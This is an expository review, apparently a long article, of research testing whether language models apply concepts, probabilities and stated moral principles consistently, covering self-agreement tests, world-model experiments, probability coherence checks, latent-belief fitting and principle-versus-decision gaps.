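Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the usual test, but it passed all five other tests on 58% of puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the models could not have seen in training, none of the five models passed all five of those tests on more than 8%. The researchers mostly used low reasoning settings, so the models may be able to do better.

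Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass five tests instead of one. Random slips also contribute. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but it did so in both runs on only 146.

The researchers wanted to separate slips from a real difficulty in using a rule in new ways, so they took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2% with the same test repeated five times. Without the test that required inventing a pair, which gave the noisiest results, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Repetition alone would therefore have exposed most of the failures on these puzzles. But choosing puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already passed may have excluded the ones where it could use the rule in some ways and not others.

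Beger and colleagues also looked at cases where a model had written a correct program but made a mistake on another test. The program agreed with the mistaken answer only 21.1% of the time, which they take as evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. However, a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer, so low agreement is almost guaranteed. The remaining agreement probably comes from programs that passed the original examples but were wrong on other grids. The finding does show that most of these mistakes didn't come from faithfully applying a wrong rule.

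Even then, the model may not have inferred the correct rule in the test where it made the mistake. Each test used a new context window, so the model had to infer the rule from the examples again.

### Does a model accept what it has just produced?

One way to avoid needing an answer key is to ask a model for an example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, ask whether the result is an example. Mancoridis and colleagues did this with nine models, requesting five examples and five non-examples of each concept. GPT-4o's verdict conflicted with what it had set out to write about 32% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about 31%. For o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer, the figure was 2% or less. (The paper doubles these rates too.)

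A model can produce bad examples and still seldom disagree with itself about them. Qwen2-VL disagreed with itself on only 3% of its game-theory examples, but it failed every task that asked it to generate a game that met given conditions. The tasks were different, but a model that consistently misunderstood a concept would show the same pattern, because it would produce wrong examples and then approve them.

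When a model rejects its own answer, the mistake may be in either the answer or the grading. In one case, Claude invented a question about two people at a family reunion, where one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, but then rejected that answer when grading it.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, expanded the check into 12 tests and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 491 concepts. Some tests alter a multiple-choice question, some check whether a model's reasons support its answer, and others ask for examples or properties of a concept. *Generator-evaluator agreement* is how often a model's later judgment of its output matches what it was trying to produce. The researchers corrected this figure for chance, as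 kappa does, so 90% agreement on a yes-or-no test becomes 0.8.

In one test, a model rewrites a question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then tries to solve it. Adjusted agreement was 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.31 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.13 for GPT-5.2, though each figure has a standard error of at least 0.15. GPT-5.2 also had trouble sticking to "none of the above" in the medical conversations described earlier. It may have a bias against that option, or it may have left a correct answer among the other options by mistake and then sensibly chosen it.

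Models did much better when they only had to recognise a valid example they had written, averaging 0.89, but they still made errors on related tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the six-yard line on a football pitch as an example of something clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then answered that it did not have all those properties.

Malformed answers were rare. When the researchers repeated 200 of the checks five times, an average of 92.3% of the runs gave the most common result, so random variation explains some of the disagreement but probably not most of it. A tendency to say yes could raise agreement on some tests, and the researchers say they haven't fully separated it from consistent use of a concept. The more self-consistent models also reproduced more of a set of mistakes that physicians had confirmed, which is another reason not to treat agreement as a measure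 of correctness.

### Directions without a map

Keyon Vafa, a co-author of the Potemkin paper, has also tested whether a network that predicts well has recovered the structure behind its data. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the Manhattan directions experiment mentioned earlier. Its networks were built like small language models but trained from scratch only on turn-by-turn routes.

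Nearly every turn these networks predicted was legal, but that is weak evidence that they had learned a map. For example, in a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

The researchers therefore looked at whole sequences of turns. *Compression* tests whether a network allows the same onward routes after two different journeys that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. *Distinction* tests whether it allows different onward routes when the intersection or destination differs. A perfect map would score 1 on both. The researchers also gave each turn a fixed chance of forcing the network into a random detour.

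| Training routes | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of detour per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

A 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of the shortest-path network's routes that were valid from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of trips of that length would include at least one detour. About the same share of routes failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

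The network trained on random walks performed far better, probably because its training data included many more ways of moving between intersections. But the map the researchers reconstructed from its directions still contained impossible streets and flyovers. A network can therefore be robust in practice without having a coherent map, and its robustness depends heavily on its training data.

### Orbits without gravity

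Johannes Kepler could predict planetary orbits with ellipses, but Isaac Newton's law of gravitation also explained the orbits and applied to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned the law that explains them. They trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly.

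They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law says that this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions were poor, although a network that already represented masses and distances should learn this law easily. The researchers searched for a formula to fit the predictions and got a different one for each of five samples, including one based on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

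The failure depended on how the researchers had set up the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than any other two tokens. The network never fully learned which positions were close together, so it lacked the accurate distances it needed to calculate the force.

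Liu and colleagues instead supplied coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. With a long record of past positions, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian force. So training on prediction can produce either kind of model, depending on how the data are represented and how much of the past the network can use.

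### From small networks to language models

The networks in these experiments were trained only on directions or coordinates, whereas a frontier model has also been trained on street guides and physics textbooks. We therefore can't infer from their scores whether such a model represents Manhattan or gravity coherently.

Both studies include small tests of actual language models. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about three people in three seats when the clues fixed the whole arrangement. But different sets of clues can leave the same arrangements open, and GPT-4's compression score on pairs of such sets was only 0.21. Of the eight models tested, all now old, Qwen 1.5 110B had the highest score, at 0.53.

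In the 2025 study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of their predictions were poor. But the instructions called the forces only "outcomes", so the models had to recognise them as forces before they could apply Newton's law. The study shows that the models didn't find the law unprompted, but it didn't test whether they could use it when told what the numbers were. It also covered only five solar systems.

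The method carries over to chatbots more easily than the results do. A chatbot might correctly say "see someone today" both to the man with the swollen calf and to a man with a deep cut. To check whether it has distinguished the two cases, a tester could ask whether each man can take another long flight tomorrow. A chatbot that has understood the calf case should also give the same answer about the flight whether the man's original message was terse or apologetic.

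## Do its separate answers point to one underlying belief?

Someone could ask the physician how likely it is that the man with the swollen calf has a clot, whether she would order a scan, and what odds she would accept on the result. If one degree of belief lies behind her answers, they should fit together even though the questions differ. To test this in language models, some researchers have checked whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability, and others have checked whether a single hidden number can predict its answers.

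### Checks that need no answer key

Suppose a model puts the probability of a clot (B) at 0.4. In separate conversations, it puts the probability that the calf will still be swollen in a week (A) at 0.7 if there is a clot and 0.2 if there isn't. The law of total probability then fixes the overall probability of swelling:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

That gives 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40. If the model answers 0.55 when asked directly, its answers are incoherent by 0.15. The tester can work this out without waiting a week to look at the calf. But the check doesn't show which of the four numbers is wrong, and four wrong numbers can still be consistent with each other, either by chance or because they were chosen to fit.

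The classic argument for coherence is about betting. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures incoherence as the profit a bettor could guarantee, per dollar staked, by betting at the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "clot" and 0.6 to "no clot". At those prices, a bettor can charge it 35 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents if there is a clot, and 30 cents for a ticket that pays 50 cents if there isn't. She collects 65 cents and pays out 50 cents on exactly one ticket, so she makes 15 cents whatever the scan shows.

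*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested language models' forecasts of real events against ten consistency rules. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. A set of forecasts counted as a violation if it was at least as incoherent as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, broke the rule about opposites on 58% of pairs made from prediction-market questions and 52% of pairs made from news articles.

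Language model forecasters that were more coherent also tended to be more accurate, but the link depended on the rule being tested. For a rule about conditional probabilities, the correlation between incoherence and forecasting error was 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule about opposites, it was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. A forecaster can satisfy the rule about opposites by answering 50% to everything, but the conditional rule is harder to satisfy without some grasp of how events are connected. The forecasters ran on models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and the better models may simply have been better at both coherence and accuracy.

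The result also depends on how the tester obtains the probability. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. Their sum was off by 0.293 on average when measured from the model's probability of "yes" as the next token, and by 0.122 when the model wrote out a probability. The direction of the error also changed. With next-token probabilities, Qwen effectively answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. With written probabilities, it answered "yes" to both in 47 and "no" to both in 10. The weights were the same, so some of the incoherence comes from how whatever the model represents is turned into a number.

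### The law of total probability in newer models

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models that were current in October 2026. In one problem, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model is told how often some of them have been right before. It must give the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probability of closure in each of two cases, if that source is careful and if it is careless. The correct answers are consistent with one another: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked each question in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to suit another.

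The table shows the gap between a model's direct answer and the answer implied by its other probabilities, measured in *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The gap between probabilities of 0.40 and 0.55 in the calf example would be 0.61.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Variation between wordings |
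|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The largest average gap is about 4.5 times the smallest, and the two most coherent models have average gaps of less than two percentage points. The last two columns come from questions that Potash asked in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from answers that conflict under every wording. The persistent gap gives extra weight to large errors, so it can exceed the average gap. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same average gap, but much of GLM's seems to come from instability, which averaging several answers would reduce, while more of Gemini's remains under every wording. These estimates are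 rough, and the persistent gap is clearly above zero only for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5.

In the simpler problems that stated every probability, no model had an average gap above 0.055. That mainly shows that the models can calculate, since two correct calculations always agree. Problems that used words such as "usually" were more informative because the models had to choose their own numbers. In the hardest of these, about claims with several parts, the average gap was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.23 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

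A model can get an overall estimate wrong even when its answers to the component questions imply the correct one. DeepSeek V4-Pro had to estimate what percentage of batteries would keep their capacity if technicians charged all of them slowly. It answered 67.35%, the exact figure for the batteries that had actually been charged slowly. But technicians had mostly used slow charging on batteries from an older production line, which kept their capacity better under slow charging than those from the newer line. DeepSeek's answers to the component questions reflected this and implied the correct figure, 60.5%.

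In every model, larger gaps between the direct answer and the combination of its parts went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly unavoidable, because when the two disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the gap doesn't show which. When the disagreement was large, the direct answer was usually less accurate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the combination of parts was usually less accurate for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

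Asking the questions in separate conversations makes the test harder. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that probabilities given in different conversations often broke basic rules of probability, while stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue. A model with access to its earlier answers can make the next one fit them, so coherence within a dialogue is weaker evidence of a belief stored in the weights.

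### One hidden number behind sixteen answers

On the interpretationist view, a system has a belief if we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it does, even if its arithmetic is imperfect. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. For each case, they used some of a model's answers to infer a hidden degree of belief, called a *latent belief*, and then used it to predict the model's other answers.

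They used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the unknown was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, given a profile from a US health survey. In the second, it was whether a particular player in the party game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, given a transcript of the game so far. In the third, it was which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

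Each model answered 16 separate questions about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve asked for decisions under stated conditions, in three framings:

| Framing | Example for kidney disease |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen if the probability of disease is at least 20% |
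| Costs | Missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient |
| Bet | Win 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |

All three examples call for the same decision. If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet has an expected gain of 4*p* and an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 20%. The researchers used four versions of each framing, with thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

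They assumed that the hidden number affects each decision through this equation:

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of the belief

The equation means that the more strongly the model believes the patient is ill, the more likely it is to screen. The value of β sets how sharply its choices respond to the belief. Together, α and β determine the threshold, the belief at which the model is equally likely to screen or not. Suppose the threshold is 20%:

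| Hidden belief | Chance of screening, β = 0.5 | Chance of screening, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 4% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 94% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.6% |

With a β of 2, the model comes close to following a rule, while with a β of 0.5 it tends to do what its belief implies but often does the opposite. For the question asking for a numerical probability, the researchers assumed that the model's answers scatter around the hidden number itself, which puts that number on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

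This is a real test only because the equation is simple. If any formula were allowed, a single number could reproduce all 16 answers, because its digits could encode them one by one. This equation allows only a steady rise, so unrelated answers will fit it badly.

### How well the number predicts

The researchers fitted the equations on most of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they estimated the hidden number from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then did the reverse, using the decisions to predict the answers about likelihood.

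They scored the predictions with a *concordance index*. Among pairs of cases on which the model gave different answers, this is the fraction that the prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions scored between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the hidden number accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Results were much worse for less capable models. The nine ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, through Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and DeepSeek V3.2 to GPT-5.6 Terra. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, made almost no difference to the predictions.

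In a harder version, the researchers fitted the equation on two of the framings and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with domains, and with framings and domains together. They could no longer fit a separate threshold for each question and had to use the one implied by the instructions. Predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones. Someone who had seen only how a strong model bets on werewolves could therefore predict fairly well how it would screen patients under a stated threshold.

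The weaker models also reacted to the framing. Many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision without one. Some people do the same because they dislike risk, so this needn't be irrational. But it means a weak model's decisions can follow a single belief within each framing and still disagree across framings. In the strongest models, these effects largely disappeared, and the answer to the direct probability question provided more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

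Every question in the study concerned a yes-or-no fact and called for a single decision, so the results don't cover choosing among six possible diagnoses or managing a treatment over weeks. Part of the concordance also comes from the cases themselves. Two doctors who had never met would both rank a diabetic 75-year-old ahead of a healthy 30-year-old, so one doctor's answers would partly predict the other's.

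The method also tests a belief about one case at a time, so passing it doesn't show that a language model has a theory of kidney disease. Suppose a model gave one patient a 60% chance of disease and gave 20% to another whose profile differed only in an irrelevant detail. It would still pass if each patient's 16 answers were consistent with that patient's probability. A stable theory of the disease would also have to account for the difference between the two probabilities.

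### Stated probabilities and actual decisions

Wilder also worked on a study with less favourable results, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide. The four tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children.

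Their main test checks whether the stated probability contains all the information the model used in its decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% chance of heart disease but diagnoses it in 50 of them. If the decisions add nothing to the stated probability, about ten patients in each group of 50 should have the disease. If 15 of the diagnosed patients and only five of the others have it, the decisions used information missing from the stated probability.

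All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test, though by quite different amounts. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout. The decisions generally moved in the right direction as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception, Llama 4 Scout on fever.

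This can be reconciled with the latent-belief results. Smolin and Wilder test whether a stated probability predicts the model's decisions, while Yamin and colleagues test whether the decisions reveal anything about the patient beyond that probability. Both can be true because a model that rounds its probabilities might give 20% to two patients but still treat only the slightly sicker one as ill. For a doctor relying on the stated number, the practical risk is small with the stronger models in this study and larger with Llama 4 Scout.

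Yamin and colleagues also checked the law of total probability on the same tasks. The models were usually much less coherent than a simple statistical method trained on the true probabilities, and no model was best throughout. Models whose decisions agreed well with their stated probabilities did not necessarily satisfy the law, so passing one kind of test is weak evidence of passing the other.

### Does a belief survive alongside the others?

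A model can hold two beliefs equally strongly even if one fits less well with everything else it finds plausible. For example, it might be equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) measures this difference with *graded belief stability*. The measure considers each of the other statements the model doesn't reject, and checks whether the belief stays above a set threshold when that statement is assumed to be true. The score is the share of statements for which it does, so a belief that stays above the threshold for 88 of 100 statements scores 0.88.

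The researchers trained probes to read from a network's internal activity whether it treated a statement as true, false or neither, rather than asking the models for probabilities. They applied the probes to 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion weights, released between February 2024 and March 2025. Typical stability was 0.88 for statements about where cities are, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for statements about what drugs treat.

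The probabilities behind these scores were almost never exactly coherent. At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements satisfied every rule the researchers checked. Exact coherence is a harsh standard for measured quantities, because missing by a thousandth counts as a failure, so the researchers also calculated the smallest correction that would make each pair coherent. The typical correction was 1.5 percentage points per probability for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for definitions. These figures depend on the probe as well as the model, and another type of probe gave larger departures from coherence.

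To see whether stability affects behaviour, the researchers paired beliefs of equal strength and then challenged the models on them three times. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The effect was statistically clear in only 11 of them, and in one it clearly went the other way. How strongly a model holds a belief affects whether it gives way under questioning, and these results suggest that how well its other beliefs support it may matter too.

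### One view or a mixture of views?

The tests so far have treated variation in a model's answers as scatter around a single belief. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) suggests instead that a model holds a mixture of views, each with its own probability. Each view takes every basic statement to be either true or false, and the context affects which view shapes the answer. Suppose views with a total probability of 0.7 class a swollen calf after a flight as urgent, and the rest class it as a strain. The model then supports "see someone today" to degree 0.7, even though no single view is uncertain.

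To sample different views, the researchers put an irrelevant sentence on a related topic before each question and compared the answers with those to the original question. For example, they put a remark about tourists at a castle before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. Across 16 models, including several from the Llama and Mistral families, answers that stayed the same were more likely to be right. On simple arithmetic problems, this method ranked right answers above wrong ones 92% of the time, compared with 86% for repeating the same question. On high-school statistics, both methods were only slightly better than chance, at 60% and 58%.

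These results fit the mixture account, but they would also fit a single weak belief that an irrelevant sentence can nudge. The two accounts predict different patterns across several answers given in the same context, which should shift together if the context selects a view and independently if each answer is separate noise around one belief.

An additional experiment by Smolin and Wilder comes close to testing this. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half the variation in the probabilities came from which passage the model had written. They also collected all 16 answers after each passage. Answers that followed the same passage usually predicted each other better than answers that followed different passages did, though the latter still predicted each other to some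 extent.

Both accounts therefore seem partly right for these two models. The weights supply a rough belief that is the same at the start of every conversation, and the reasoning within a conversation shifts that belief, which changes the later answers. If the man with the swollen calf asks a chatbot three questions in one conversation, the answers may fit together well, but they may fit less well with the answers he would have got in a new conversation the next day.

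### How incoherent answers can come from one belief

People break the rules of probability too, yet we routinely explain what they do by their beliefs, usually successfully. In the best-known error, the conjunction fallacy, people judge "A and B" to be more likely than A alone. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 a task on which people had made several kinds of error. GPT-5 made fewer kinds, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to almost exactly 1.

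A belief can be distorted when it is turned into an answer. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) applied two theories of human judgment to language models. One theory is that people reason correctly about probability but with random noise, and the other is that they estimate probabilities from a few imagined examples. Both imply that stated probabilities are pulled towards 50%.

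Suppose a doctor's actual beliefs about three possible causes of a patient's swelling are 50%, 30% and 20%, and each number she states is pulled a fifth of the way towards 50%. She will say 50%, 34% and 26%, which add up to 110%, so a bettor could take money from her. But if she is asked how likely the second cause is and how likely it is not to be the cause, she will say 34% and 66%, which is coherent. Her numbers also rank the three causes in the same order as her beliefs, and anyone who knows about the pull can work out those beliefs and predict which tests she will order. According to Li and colleagues, research on human judgment finds the same pattern, with totals near 100% for two possibilities and above 100% for three or more.

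Answers can also be perfectly coherent but carry no information about the case. Li and colleagues point out that a system satisfies all their checks if it gives a probability of 1/3 to each of three labels and 2/3 to each of their opposites, whatever the text.

A regular distortion like the doctor's could explain why weaker models apply different thresholds to bets and to plain decisions, since the shift is about the same in each case. It doesn't explain most of the persistent incoherence Potash found. In Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, the gaps mostly varied in size and direction from problem to problem, so no single correction would recover a coherent set of beliefs from their answers.

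## Does a model decide cases by the principles it states?

A researcher can test whether a model follows its stated principles by asking it for a principle, giving it cases where the principle applies, and counting how often its decisions match. Researchers have used a similar test, called policy capturing, on doctors and found that the weights they stated were only a rough guide to their decisions. As with the probability questions, the general question and the cases should go in separate conversations.

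A model *professes* a principle when it states one in answer to a question. Its developer may also have *written* principles for it in a public document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude. A model that breaks a professed principle may have contradicted itself. If it breaks a written one, it may have learned the principle poorly, or the principle may be vague or conflict with another in the same document.

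### What a mismatch can mean

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked GPT-4.1 whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it answered yes. They then put it in control of a car that would hit five pedestrians unless it swerved into someone else. GPT-4.1 chose to swerve when one other person was in the way but not when two were, and the researchers counted this as a departure from its stated principle.

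These answers could be inconsistent. If GPT-4.1 answered yes because it chooses whatever causes the fewest deaths, it should choose to swerve both times, since two deaths are fewer than five.

It could also be a legitimate exception. Someone can hold that killing is acceptable only if it saves at least four times as many people as it kills, which allows killing one person to save five but not killing two to save five.

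The case may also be badly designed. The general question covered only sacrificing one life to save five, so no answer about two lives can contradict the model's answer to it. The general question was also about what is acceptable, while the case was about what the car should do, and an act can be acceptable without being required.

More cases would help to separate these explanations. Someone with the four-to-one rule would swerve into two people to save ten, but not into one person to save three. If no threshold fits a model's answers, inconsistency becomes more likely. GPT-4.1's justification was that swerving would harm two people who were not otherwise at risk. This doesn't show which explanation is right, because the same was true of the one person in the case where its answer was to swerve.

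### Measuring the gap

Gu and colleagues wrote 23 general questions on topics such as risk, fairness and moral dilemmas, each with several cases. They asked each general question in ten wordings to estimate how often a model endorsed a principle, then measured how often it chose the option that matched the principle in the cases. If a model endorses a principle 90% of the time and follows it in 50% of cases, the deviation between the two rates is 0.40.

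The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The deviation varied a good deal by subject. GPT-4.1 deviated by 0.203 on fairness and 0.617 on reciprocity, while Gemini deviated by 0.248 on fairness and 0.288 on reciprocity.

The researchers also calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *p* is the share of general answers that endorse the principle and *q* is the share of cases that follow it:

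divergence = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

GPT-4.1 averaged 0.697 and Gemini 0.424, and the researchers conclude that context changes GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more. That doesn't follow, because the formula uses the same two shares as the simple deviation and doesn't measure what happens inside the model. It gives more weight to departures from a nearly unanimous statement. A change from 50% to 90% gives 0.37 and a change from 99% to 59% gives 1.22, although both are 40 points. GPT-4.1's higher score may only mean that it answered the general questions more uniformly.

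The researchers dropped a third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it stayed neutral in 84% of its answers to general questions in most subjects, although it did take sides in the cases. Ignoring neutral answers would favor evasive models, since a model's decisions can't contradict principles it never stated.

Some of the general questions didn't ask for a principle. One asked whether people put looks ahead of money when choosing a partner, and GPT-4.1 said yes. It then chose the better-looking of two partners when playing a man called Peter, but the richer one when playing a woman called Kate. Since only the names and genders had changed, this is some evidence of a stereotype. But GPT-4.1 had described what people do, not said how it would choose. Another question did ask for a principle, which was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in occupations. The matching case made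 the model call a nurse either "she" or "he", so a single answer couldn't show whether it was following the principle.

### Steady opinions and inferred rules

Earlier research gave a more favourable picture of models' values, but it compared their answers with each other, not with a stated principle. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, put 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, counting rewordings and translations, to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and other models of the time. A consistent model that called euthanasia morally acceptable, for instance, would usually also support legalising it. The large models were at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered the questions on controversial US topics. Both the people and the chat models were less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights.

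The scoring probably overstated the models' consistency relative to people's. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to each option, whereas people picked one option. If a model's probability of "yes" falls from 55% to 45%, its score changes only slightly, but a person whose view shifts just as little from "yes" to "no" is scored as having completely reversed it.

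Different answers to related questions can also be reasonable. Moore and colleagues point out that someone may object to euthanasia morally without wanting it to be illegal. In Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?* (2024), Jared Moore adds that perfect consistency is often undesirable, because people may want a model to represent a range of views.

Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024), in *SaGE*, tried to measure the principles behind models' answers. They generated five paraphrases of each of 10,000 moral questions and collected answers from 11 models, all released by 2023. A language model then wrote a rule of thumb to fit each question and answer. Software turned each rule into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the SaGE score is based on how similar the five rules for a question are.

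Suppose a model twice advises someone to tell a friend that her partner is cheating. One answer might produce the rule "be honest with your friends" and the other "protect your friends from harm". The score would fall because the reasons differ, even though the advice is the same. Comparing only the verdicts would miss this difference.

The weakness is that the tested model never stated either rule. A second model inferred them, and it could infer different rules from two answers that rest on the same consideration. It could also add ideas that weren't in the answer. In one example that the researchers gave it to imitate, the question is when a losing battle is worth fighting, and the answer is "It is never worth it." The rule of thumb given for that answer is "Cowardice saves you from fights you cannot win", but the answer doesn't mention cowardice.

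The highest reported score was 0.681, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, when the researchers compared the answers themselves. When they compared the rules of thumb, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.478, and Llama 2 13B scored highest, at 0.575. These scores are not percentages of consistent answers.

The formula is also hard to interpret. It multiplies the average similarity of the rules by an entropy term, divides by that term's maximum, and subtracts the result from 1. With the usual definition of entropy, five identical rules would score 0, although the paper treats higher scores as more consistent. So the reported scores can't come from the formula as printed, and they look more like average similarities.

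In a test on 500 questions, GPT-3.5's score rose from 0.438 to 0.548 when the instructions included a human-written rule of thumb. Some of the inconsistency may therefore arise because a model has several acceptable principles available and no instruction about which to use.

### Holding to one moral theory

Researchers can assign a model a moral theory, which is more systematic than a rule of thumb. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested three small open models (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b). The models had to reason from duties, from outcomes or from the character of the person acting, and they answered three versions of a question about each scenario. Gemini-based software and human annotators translated the answers into formal statements about what is obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Two answers contradict each other if, for example,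 one requires telling the truth and the other permits lying in the same circumstances.

Contradiction rates ranged from almost zero to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. Three answers make only three pairs to compare, so one model's rate on one scenario can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Seven contradictory pairs out of nine would give 78%, so the highest rate probably comes from only a few comparisons. The versions of a question also introduced slightly different moral tensions, which might justify different answers.

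Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tested whether keeping to one moral theory leads to better answers. They tested six OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5, on 100 moral scenarios from existing benchmarks. The models reasoned either in four set steps or without set steps, and either drew on any theory or kept to one. The table shows average accuracy.

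| | Any theory | One assigned theory |
|---|---|---|
| Four set steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Free-form reasoning | 53.8% | 54.0% |

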